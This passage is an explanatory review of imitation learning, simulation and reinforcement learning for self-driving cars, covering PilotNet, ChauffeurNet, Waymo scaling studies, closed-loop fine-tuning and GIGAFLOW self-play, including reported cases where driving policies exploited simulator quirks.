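Cloning doesn't always fail this way. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The policy then drove for hours on familiar and new routes without collisions or human help. It also drove in a town not in the training data. The policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so any errors had plenty of time to build up.

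These results are Kieto's own observations. There was no fixed set of test routes and no log of infractions, as the paper openly acknowledges. Still, hours of driving without a crash are very different from 60 failed missions, and several differences in the set-up could explain this:

- Past controls were not an input. The policy did receive its speed and a quarter of a second of history, so some copying was still possible.
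- The road was empty. The autopilot aimed for a constant 18 miles an hour and ignored traffic lights, and only 2% of the training examples included any braking. Keeping the same speed was nearly always correct, in the tests as well as in the recordings.
- The policy received 25 points along the centre of the lane, covering the next 50 metres. The simulator computed them from its own map and the car's exact position. Lee's drone knew where its next waypoint was, but had to find a way between the trees from its camera.
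- Each recording started with the car up to 25 centimetres to one side and up to 3 degrees off course. The autopilot's corrections gave the policy some examples of recovery.

The lane points are probably the most important difference, because they make the correct steering easy to work out at every moment. Kieto has not tested the policy without them, so this is a guess. The policy sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the training data contained no deviations that large. The experiment shows that cloning can work for a long time when the right cue is always available and mistakes are easy to correct. There was no traffic and there were no pedestrians, so it provides very little evidence about how cloning would handle them.

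### What open-loop scores measure

The same weakness affects tests on real driving data. Many researchers have compared driving systems on nuScenes, a public data set, by measuring how closely each planned path matches the one the human drove. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a planner could match the best published results without a camera, using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and heading. They attribute this partly to an unbalanced data set.

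A planner that would hit a child every time one ran into the road can still have an excellent average score on recordings, because such events are rare. On a clear, straight road, a planner that assumes constant speed and direction will be almost exactly right. At 50 kilometres an hour, it predicts that the car will travel about 42 metres in three seconds. If a child runs out and the driver brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after 16 metres and the prediction is wrong by about 26 metres. But if this happens in one clip out of a thousand, it adds only 2.6 centimetres to the average error.

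Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results. They tested 82 versions of a driving model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They measured closed-loop results with the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

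One earlier measure sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts disagreements with the expert. Its correlation with the driving score was only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Another, which counts errors larger than 10% of the expert's steering angle, reached 0.56. The best earlier measure reached about 0.61.

Their own measure gives more weight to frames where the model is uncertain. In simplified form, it is

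(1/N) Σ u_i^γ ℓ(π(s_i), a_i)

This is the cloning loss with an extra factor for each frame. To find u_i, a program runs the network several times with random parts switched off and calculates the variance of its outputs. The exponent γ controls how much the uncertainty matters. If γ is 1, a frame with ten times the variance counts ten times as much. The full measure adds up several errors weighted this way. The weighting keeps an hour of empty motorway from outweighing a few difficult seconds, provided that the network's outputs vary more in those seconds.

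The correlation rose to 0.69, and to 0.80 when Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in driving scores, so the measure is useful for discarding bad models but too weak to approve a good one. The 82 versions also included some that ran with 10% to 30% of their connections randomly disabled, and predicting results across such a wide range of quality is easier than choosing between two good models.

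The measure was also tested on small real vehicles. In short staged tests with traffic lights and moving toys, it predicted results better than the alternatives, but on longer outdoor routes, plain unweighted error predicted the driving score better. Nobody has yet shown that the measure works for full-sized cars.

Uncertainty estimates may also fail to reveal that a policy is repeating its last command. Such a policy can be very consistent, and several networks trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut. Lee's drone had a safety feature that reacted when five predictors disagreed about what would happen next, but it was not active in the last second before any of the 27 crashes Lee examined. This is a reason for caution about Aich and colleagues' measure, though not a direct test of it, because the feature measured disagreement about the next situation rather than the next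 action.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding past commands from the policy may not stop it from copying them, because it can often get the same information from other inputs. When Lee withheld the last command from the cloned drone, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Withholding both inputs after three rounds of DAgger stopped the direct copying, but the policy then agreed with the expert's choice of manoeuvre only 78% of the time. A drone needs to know its velocity to judge when to turn or brake, even though velocity also gives the policy a shortcut in the recordings.

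More selective methods try to remove only the harmful information. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy isn't penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. This improved results on simulated robots, but engineers have to know in advance which cue causes the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This encourages it to use visible evidence, such as free space and traffic lights, though it still receives the speed as an input.

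When nobody knows which cue is misleading, de Haan and colleagues suggest training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that works best. Twenty possible cues have more than a million subsets, so the method tests a sample of them and uses the results to guide the search. It needs either an expert who can label new situations or a place where the policy can act and be scored. With a real aircraft, it therefore carries the same risk as DAgger.

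Adding recovery data discourages the shortcut in a different way. When a gust or a deliberate disturbance pushes the vehicle off course, the correct command differs from the last one, so repeating it becomes a worse strategy. Recording this data takes the expert's time and carries some risk, and a large amount may be needed. Lee's 603 supervised missions didn't stop the copying, perhaps because the training set still included the original 5.5 million frames, and repeating the last command was nearly correct in most of them.

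Closed-loop testing is the most direct way to discover a shortcut, though it doesn't fix it. It requires either a simulator, which has its own inaccuracies, or a real vehicle that someone is prepared to lose. Although 60 failures in 60 missions are enough to reject a policy, showing that a policy is reliable can take many more runs, because even 60 straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence limit.

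Engineers can first run two easier checks on existing recordings. One is to compare the policy's score with that of a rule that repeats the last command. If the scores are close, the policy's score is almost no evidence that it can drive. The other is to swap the camera image for one from a different situation and see whether the command changes. Lee's swap test used the same 5,000 frames on which the policy had looked nearly perfect.

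## How much does more human driving data help a car?

Lee's drone copied its own last command even though it had trained on 5.5 million frames, so a large dataset doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself. Developers of self-driving cars have still expanded their recordings of human driving from tens of hours to hundreds of thousands. The extra recordings help mostly in ordinary traffic. They help much less with hazards that few drivers ever meet, because even a very large log contains only a few examples of them.

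### PilotNet

In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA repeated the ALVINN experiment with computers 25 years newer. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, later named PilotNet. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while people drove, mostly in New Jersey. A computer logged the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight gives 0 instead of infinity. A network with about 250,000 adjustable weights then learned to predict 1/r from a single image.

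The team had recorded about 72 hours of driving by the end of March 2016, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow. It left lane changes and turns out of the training data, and gave curves a larger share than they have on the road. As with ALVINN, the team used geometry to create examples of recovery. Side cameras showed the road from off-centre, software shifted and rotated other images, and the team labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the car back into place within two seconds.

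On a typical local drive, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. The team assumed in its simulator tests that each human takeover lasts six seconds. If that holds on the road, 98% means about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of motorway without a takeover.

By 2020, PilotNet could steer for about 500 kilometres of motorway between takeovers, up from about 10 in early versions. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) excludes places where motorways split or merge from these figures. NVIDIA by then had a fleet recording data in the United States, Japan and Europe, but the fifty-fold improvement can't be attributed to data alone because the team also changed the network, the controller and the images. Giving the network a sharper view of the distant road alone increased the distance between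 failures in simulation by about 50%.

Several times, performance rose as the team added driving data and then levelled off, often because some of the labels were wrong. When the team removed the errors, performance rose again to a higher plateau. A few mislabelled clips did harm far out of proportion to their number.

A demonstration in Las Vegas showed that the benefit of recordings can be limited to the conditions in which they were made. The team trained PilotNet on drives around the demonstration course in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. New recordings of the altered course fixed both problems, but this solution requires someone to return to the same place and record again before the drive that matters.

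### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 20 times as much driving as PilotNet's first version used. Their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo, supplied about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers also made the task easier by using a separate perception program to locate other road users. The network received an overhead map of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres, showing the lanes, traffic lights, intended route and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian. The network then output the car's path for the next two seconds, which a conventional controller followed.

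The team hid the car's earlier path in half of the training examples to discourage the policy from copying past actions. In simulation, the cloned policy then handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following. But when a car was parked beside the road, the policy hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

Bansal and colleagues added disturbed paths to the recordings. Software moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of these curves ran off the road or into other vehicles, and the team kept them on purpose. It then added penalties for such outcomes. The collision penalty is

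L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

B(x, y) is the network's predicted probability that its own car will cover the point (x, y) on the map at a given moment. Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies that point and 0 otherwise, and WH is the number of points. If the network gives a 30% probability to a point inside a parked van, that point adds 0.3 to the sum. The recorded drivers never hit anything, so without the disturbed paths this penalty would have had almost no effect after the first rounds of training.

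Each version drove 20 simulated variations of each test:

| Training | Recovery after starting off course on a bend | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Never | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| Disturbed paths added | Half the time | Hit it about half the time |
| Penalties added as well | Half the time | Hit it about half the time |
| Same, with copying at half weight | Always | Hit it about half the time |
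| Same, with copying switched off in half of the examples | Always | Hit it 10% of the time |

The version in the last row also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. But it twice tried to pass a slow car too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road, and Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. On recordings, it made larger errors than plain cloning, the same reversal that Lee found with drones.

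Sixty days of driving were therefore not enough for this network to learn from copying alone. The team didn't vary the amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether 600 or 6,000 days would have been enough.

### What the human driver teaches in each design

PilotNet is an end-to-end system, so the network has to learn both to find the road and to follow it from the driver's steering. In a modular system such as ChauffeurNet, developers can train perception on labelled images and need recorded driving only to teach the system what path to take. Kapse notes that end-to-end learning depends on large and varied driving data, while the perception modules in a modular system depend heavily on labelled examples.

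Artificial examples are also easier to create for a modular planner, because software can redraw a box half a metre to the left without leaving any sign of the change. PilotNet's engineers had to warp photographs as if the world were flat, which bent poles and lamp posts. In 2019 PilotNet's simulator scores kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues found that the network was inferring where the human had driven from the distortions, which the simulator also produced. They largely fixed this problem by training on hand-marked lane centres instead of the drivers' paths.

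### Hundreds of thousands of hours

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a much larger Waymo study, tested how performance changes with scale. It used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, over 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. The data covers 5.6 million miles and excludes any driving by software. The recordings include busy junctions and roadworks, but most of the driving is less interesting, such as going straight. For comparison, Hu and colleagues (2023) at the London company Wayve used 4,700 hours to train a model that generates driving video.

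The network received the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users. It predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, including the Waymo car. It chose each small movement from a fixed list, so the team could measure its error with cross-entropy.

The team trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on seven computing budgets. On a fixed budget, a small network can process many examples and a large one only a few. For each budget, the team found the combination with the lowest error, and then fitted a curve through the results:

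N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

Here C is the amount of computing, and N and D are the best numbers of weights and training examples for that amount. With ten times the computing, the best network has about 4.3 times as many weights and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Conversely, a developer with ten times as many examples would want roughly 190 times the computing, though the stated uncertainty in the exponent allows anything from 100 to about 430 times.

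The error itself followed

L(C) = aC^b + L_∞

where a, b and L_∞ are fitted constants and b is negative. If b were −0.1, for illustration, ten times the computing would remove about a fifth of the error above L_∞, and another tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what was left. The constant L_∞ is a floor that more scale doesn't lower. Part of it may be real unpredictability, since nobody can be sure whether the car ahead will turn left at the next junction. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited data set, overlapping examples and a rather sparse description of each scene also contribute.

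The number of failures in closed-loop tests also fell as training was scaled up, again towards a floor. After a short extra round of training to follow a route, each network drove the car through 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users replayed recordings, while others ran learned policies. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had.

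This looks inconsistent with the weak link that Aich and colleagues found between open-loop scores and driving. Baniodeh and colleagues say the results differ because most earlier studies compared different designs, while theirs changed only the scale of one simple design. That seems right, so their result is no reason to trust open-loop scores when choosing between two different systems.

The closed-loop result is also limited evidence about safety, because a car that drives much more cautiously than the human counts as a failure. Fewer failures therefore mean more humanlike driving, but not necessarily fewer collisions. The team adjusted each network's assertiveness on the same scenes it used for the test. It also acknowledges that its budgets cover too small a range to establish that closed-loop results follow a power law. Because networks, examples and computing all grew together, the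 curves don't show what more driving data would achieve alone.

One result suggests that recordings of the other road users around a car could be a cheaper source of driving data. Networks trained only on those road users' movements still predicted the Waymo car's path fairly well, and ten miles of observed driving helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own cars made all the observations, so the ratio may be worse for footage from elsewhere. The ratio also applies to a planner that works from tracked positions. A network that steers from camera images can't learn from another car's driving in the same way, because nobody recorded the view from that car.

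### Once in ten million miles

If a hazard, such as a mattress sliding off the lorry ahead, occurs once in 10 million miles, the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's study would contain 0.56 examples on average, with a 57% chance of containing none. A log of 100 million miles would contain ten on average, though chance could easily make it five or 15.

At 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's data, driving 100 million miles takes 8 million hours. A log with ten rows a second would have 288 billion rows. If a mattress falls onto the road in ten incidents lasting five seconds each, 500 of those rows show it.

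The ten drivers also won't all have reacted in the same way. Some will have braked and others swerved, at different speeds and with different traffic beside them. A network trained to minimise squared error can learn from these conflicting examples a response that no driver chose. If five drivers swerve two metres to the left and five swerve two metres to the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is to drive straight into the mattress. A network that gives each possible movement a probability, as Baniodeh and colleagues' does, can represent both choices, but it still has only ten cases from which to learn when to go left or right.

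Hazards like this are not rare when taken together. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a fleet would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, and it would nearly always be a different kind from the last. A policy therefore has to apply what it learned from one kind of hazard to another, and its average error over ordinary driving is a poor guide to whether it can.

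### Looking for rare scenes

Instead of recording everything and hoping, developers can decide which recordings deserve attention. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, argue that large amounts of ordinary driving bring rapidly diminishing returns. They propose to score each scene s by

V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)

where R is the physical risk in the scene, U is the model's uncertainty about it, D is how far it differs from the existing training data, and the weights w set the importance of each. The scores change as the model improves, because a scene that it has mastered no longer has much to teach. Of the public data sets they list, one from NVIDIA has 310,895 clips from around the world, while a recent one from Waymo has only 4,021, chosen for difficulty.

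Giving rare scenes more weight in training has limits. For the 500 mattress rows to make up even 0.1% of the loss, each would need about 576,000 times the weight of an ordinary row. The network would then train on the same ten incidents over and over, and might learn to brake for a billboard that appeared in several of them. A wrong label on one of those rows would also get 576,000 times the usual weight.

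New examples are better than repeated ones. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which used 30,000 hours of driving and found large gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo found such scenes for its 4,021 clips. Programs used hand-written rules and an AI model that can interpret images to search the logs for events such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles. In a trial, this reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

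That is still one mile in about 3,300, so the scenes as a group are around 3,000 times as common as the falling mattress. At 20 seconds each, the clips should total about 22 hours, but the paper gives 12. People drove in some clips and Waymo's own software drove in others, so the collection isn't purely a record of human skill.

For scenes like these, distance from the recorded path is a poor measure, since braking and swerving may both be right. Waymo's raters therefore scored three possible paths for each validation clip from 0 to 10. They normally took off two points for a safety problem, a late reaction or breaking the law, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 11 metres a second or more, that means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds. Outside those limits the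 score falls quickly, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets about 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4.

Training on the rare scenes raised a simple model's average score from 7.14 to 7.22. Views from additional cameras added another 0.08, and generating several candidate paths added 0.09. The model trained on only 2,037 clips, about 11 hours, so these figures don't show what a much larger collection would achieve. They suggest that a few thousand well-chosen scenes improve the score only slightly. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have got through the scene.

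### Recording the reason

NVIDIA has tried to get more out of each recording by adding the reason for the driver's decision. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that learns in three stages. It first learns to predict about six seconds of the recorded path from two seconds of history. It then learns to write a short explanation before it chooses a path. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for good explanations and for actions that match them.

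The labelling method is meant to prevent the shortcuts that make cloned policies fail. Labellers usually pick a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. They first list what could have influenced the driver, using only the two seconds before that moment, and then watch what the driver did. If the car slowed down for a stopped vehicle, the explanation has to name that vehicle and can't cite "sunny weather" or general caution instead. People write about a tenth of the labels, and AI models write the rest.

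NVIDIA claims that the finished model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicted paths. In the company's closed-loop simulations, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are the company's own tests, and they don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the later training. Some explanations may also be wrong, since no one can confirm from a recording why the driver braked. NVIDIA says it built the system because driving models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, despite larger models and more data.

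### Do cars inherit their drivers' faults?

People speed, follow too closely and look away from the road, and a policy that copies them perfectly will do the same. More data makes this worse in one respect, because the policy learns to copy bad habits more accurately. The usual reply is that developers can filter the recordings and correct the policy afterwards.

PilotNet provides some evidence for this reply. NVIDIA asked its drivers to pay full attention but otherwise drive as usual, and they typically strayed about 34 centimetres from the centre of the lane. After training on lane centres marked by hand, PilotNet strayed about 20 centimetres in simulation. Engineers could reduce this error because they could measure it and knew where the car should be.

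Filtering also works for obvious violations. Alpamayo's labellers exclude clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and Waymo's scaling study used only data from Waymo's safety drivers. ChauffeurNet's penalties do more than filtering because they let a network learn from a collision without copying it. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped two of the models tested on Waymo's rare scenes, and that it helped more when the raters' scores were the reward.

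Faults that almost everyone shares are harder to remove. If most drivers start braking half a second later than they could, no single clip looks wrong, and a car trained on the recordings learns the same delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. Raters can mark down late reactions only if they notice them, and their own idea of a normal reaction comes from human driving.

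Filtering out bad examples does the most harm where recordings are scarcest. Removing three from a million ordinary lane changes makes no difference. But if three of the ten drivers who encountered the falling mattress reacted badly, removing their recordings leaves only seven, and replacing those three would take another 30 million miles of driving on average.

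## What does training in simulation add, and what fails to carry over?

A simulator can put a mattress in front of a car thousands of times without hurting anyone. It also lets the policy drive, so training can include situations that the policy's own mistakes create. But simulated roads, vehicles and drivers differ from real ones, so a policy trained on them can drive worse on a real road. Engineers call these differences the sim-to-real gap.

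### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest simulator replays a log. The policy controls one car, and every other road user moves as it did in the recording. This works well for testing whether the policy keeps its lane, avoids parked vehicles and recovers from small errors. But the recorded road users can't respond to what the policy does. If it brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind drives into it. If a recorded driver made room for the human to merge, the same gap opens for the policy however it behaves. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a policy can learn to wait for these guaranteed gaps instead of negotiating for space.

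In a reactive simulator, the other road users respond to the car. Some follow a hand-written rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. Others use a policy learned from human driving or a copy of the policy being trained. The simulator can test merging and giving way, but only against the kinds of drivers it includes.

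Many simulators of both kinds reduce a street to lanes and boxes, so they can't test a policy that steers from camera images. A learned world model can, because it generates those images by predicting what the car's sensors would record after a given action. Xu and colleagues list GAIA, DriveDreamer and Cosmos-Drive-Dreams as examples, and describe using them to create rare scenes and to replay a drive with a different outcome. They also warn that simulated data can drift from real traffic behavior unless engineers calibrate it. A world model is probably least reliable for events like skids on ice, because its training recordings contain few of them. The images could look convincing even if the car's motion were wrong.

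### Closed-loop fine-tuning

DAgger needs an expert to label the situations a policy gets into, while closed-loop fine-tuning gets its labels from the log. The policy drives from a recorded starting point, a program measures how far the policy has drifted from the human's path, and training teaches it to return.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, introduced a version called CAT-K, short for "closest among top K". Their network controls simulated road users. Every half second, it assigns a probability to each of 2,048 short movements. Training has four steps:

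1. Engineers train the network by behaviour cloning, then place it at the start of a recorded scene.
2. A program searches all 2,048 movements for the one that would end closest to the human's next recorded position. This movement becomes the label.
3. The vehicle carries out the best of the K movements that the network rates most probable, again judged by distance to the human's next position. If the label is not among those K, the vehicle drifts.
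4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 from wherever the vehicle has ended up. At the end of the scene, training raises the probability of all the labels.

In symbols, the label and the movement carried out at step t are

label = arg min over all c of d(f(s_t, c), ŝ_{t+1})

movement = arg min over the top K of d(f(s_t, c), ŝ_{t+1})

where s_t is the vehicle's position, f(s_t, c) is where movement c would take it, ŝ_{t+1} is the human's next position and d is the distance between the two. Suppose the vehicle is 40 centimetres too far right, and the movement that would bring it back ranks 50th. With K at 32, the vehicle makes the best movement in the first 32, which might leave it 25 centimetres off, and training raises the probability of the movement that ranked 50th.

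Without the restriction to movements near the log, the network might go straight on at a junction where the human turned left, and the "correction" back to the log would then lead across the pavement. When the team let the network choose at random among its five most probable movements during fine-tuning, its score for realistic traffic fell from 0.758 to 0.648.

A network with 7 million weights scored 0.770 on Waymo's public test of traffic realism after training with CAT-K, while a 102-million-weight network of the same family scored 0.761. Careful tuning of ordinary cloning had already raised the small network's score from 0.759 to 0.767, so CAT-K accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

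Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy that drives a single car. Collisions fell by 25.7% and departures from the road by 33.9%. Over the 880 test scenes, that is a drop from about 50 collisions to 37 and from about five departures to three. The drop in departures could easily be chance.

Yadav and colleagues use a similar method for a network that outputs continuous paths. The network outputs several possible paths for the next six seconds, and training selects the one closest to the human's. The simulated car follows that path for two seconds, and the network predicts the remaining four seconds from the car's new position. After the car has followed the new prediction for two seconds, the network predicts the final two. The loss compares all three predictions with the human's path. Unlike CAT-K, the method doesn't steer the car towards the human's path at every step, though selecting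 the closest path at the start has some of the same effect.

These are the results when the policy replanned every half second:

| Data set | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off the road, ordinary training | Off the road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

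When the car followed a single six-second prediction without replanning, the two kinds of training gave similar results. Closed-loop training did better when the policy replanned often, as a real car has to. But closed-loop training only reduced compounding error and did not remove it. The nuScenes policy still collided more when it replanned every half second (3.08%) than every two seconds (2.38%).

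Yadav and Meisen added simulated traffic that was meant to react to the car. With half the traffic simulated and half replayed, collisions fell by up to 27.0% on nuScenes compared with ordinary training. At a busy Frankfurt junction, they fell by up to 79.5%, from 10.1% of scenes to 2.1%.

Reactive traffic probably contributed little to this. In a separate comparison on nuScenes, training with fully simulated traffic gave a collision rate of 2.24% at two-second replanning, against 2.38% with replayed traffic. Yadav and Meisen treat this as a benefit of reactive traffic, but Yadav and colleagues, a team that includes Meisen, report the same figures and conclude that the attempt failed. The simulated drivers had received the real drivers' later positions as goals and mostly retraced the recorded paths. The tests in both papers also used replayed traffic, so they don't measure how well the policies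 negotiate with other drivers.

### How a policy can cheat through the simulator

Some simulators are differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any network weight would alter the car's position and every later loss. Training the policy with this calculation can teach it to avoid correcting its mistakes.

Suppose the car drives for two seconds, reaches position x₁, and then makes a second prediction with loss L₂. The total effect of the weights θ on that loss is

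dL₂/dθ = ∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂x₁)(dx₁/dθ)

The term ∂L₂/∂θ improves the second prediction from wherever the car has ended up, as recovery requires. The other term changes the first two seconds of driving so that the car ends up where the second prediction is easier. Yadav and colleagues call this regretting a mistake instead of rectifying it.

Planning ahead can be part of good driving, as when a driver slows down before a bend. But a policy trained in simulation to replan every two seconds only needs the car to be in a convenient position each time it makes a new prediction. It can do well at two and four seconds without learning to recover at other times.

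Yadav and colleagues trained three policies this way, with replanning every 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds. Each had its fewest collisions at the interval used in training. When they removed the second term from the calculation, the policies coped better when they replanned more often than in training. This is good evidence that the policies had adapted to the simulator's timing. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation, that the policies adapted by seeking easier positions, is still a hypothesis.

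### Rewarding safety as well as copying

Closed-loop fine-tuning still treats the human's path as the right answer, and a collision costs nothing beyond the distance from that path. In 2022, a team at Waymo and Google added an explicit penalty. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To their knowledge, nobody had combined imitation with reinforcement learning on so much real driving before. The policy maximises

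E[Σ γ^t R_t] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the reinforcement learning objective, the second is the cloning objective, and λ sets the balance between them. In situations missing from the human recordings, only the reward can guide the policy.

The reward itself was simple:

R = min(d_car − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − d_edge, −2, 0)

Here d_car is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. The distance to the road's edge, d_edge, is negative while the car is on the road, and "clip" keeps the road-edge penalty between −2 and 0. Passing 30 centimetres from another car reduces the reward by 0.7, and driving 50 centimetres inside the road's edge reduces it by 0.5. The policy received no reward for making progress or obeying traffic rules, so it had to learn both by copying.

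To find difficult scenes, the team trained a classifier on about 86,000 segments that people had labelled. It predicted whether one of Waymo's planning programs would have a collision or near miss if the planner drove the segment again in simulation. The team then used the classifier to score another 4 million segments and picked out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. These segments were predicted to be hard for that planner, but they weren't necessarily rare.

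All the policies below trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road, and progress is how far the car drove compared with the human driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
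| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than plain cloning. On the full range of driving, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined policy. The combined policy also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit something. In another test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

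The test may understate the benefit of the reward because the other traffic was replayed from recordings and couldn't react to the simulated car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, a recorded road user ran into the car because it wasn't where the human driver's car had been. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions.

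The reward also made up for missing demonstrations. When the team trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, about 40,000, plain cloning failed on 7.66% of the hardest test segments and the combined policy on 3.61%. This is encouraging for dangerous missions, where there are few recordings to copy, provided that someone can define failure and simulate it.

### GIGAFLOW

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any recorded human driving. They used self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, places up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by one network with 6 million weights. Each road user earns rewards for reaching its destinations and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh driving.

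The size of each reward varies between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own reward settings but not anyone else's, which means it has to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know. As it improves, the traffic around it also becomes more skilled.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. That is about 180 times the distance in Waymo's scaling study. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000. Most of this driving was uneventful too, so the program discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those where the outcome differed most from the network's prediction.

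The policy beat the best earlier results on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. It collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 of 44,097 in Waymax, a simulator built around Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of the 187 collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In GIGAFLOW, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but in the simulation every road user ran the same policy with its safest settings.

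These results seriously challenge the view that a car must learn from human drivers. Reinforcement learning alone did badly in Waymo's 2022 study, but it had no reward for progress and practised among replayed traffic. GIGAFLOW added a reward for progress, did not rely on replayed traffic, and used far more simulated driving.

However, the benchmarks don't show that the policy can deal with people. The paper says the policy drove "amidst human drivers", but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, those vehicles followed paths that people had driven, but a formula determined how they responded to the car.

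### Where human data may still matter

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for its own city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of lanes. The policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on the CARLA simulator's standard test routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. In the Waymax simulator, they collided in 4.32% and 2.20% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW.

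This doesn't refute the GIGAFLOW result, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size, and the one that collided less had 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. But the study shows what can go wrong when a policy learns only from a reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, and the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

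The policy also didn't learn who should give way. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time.

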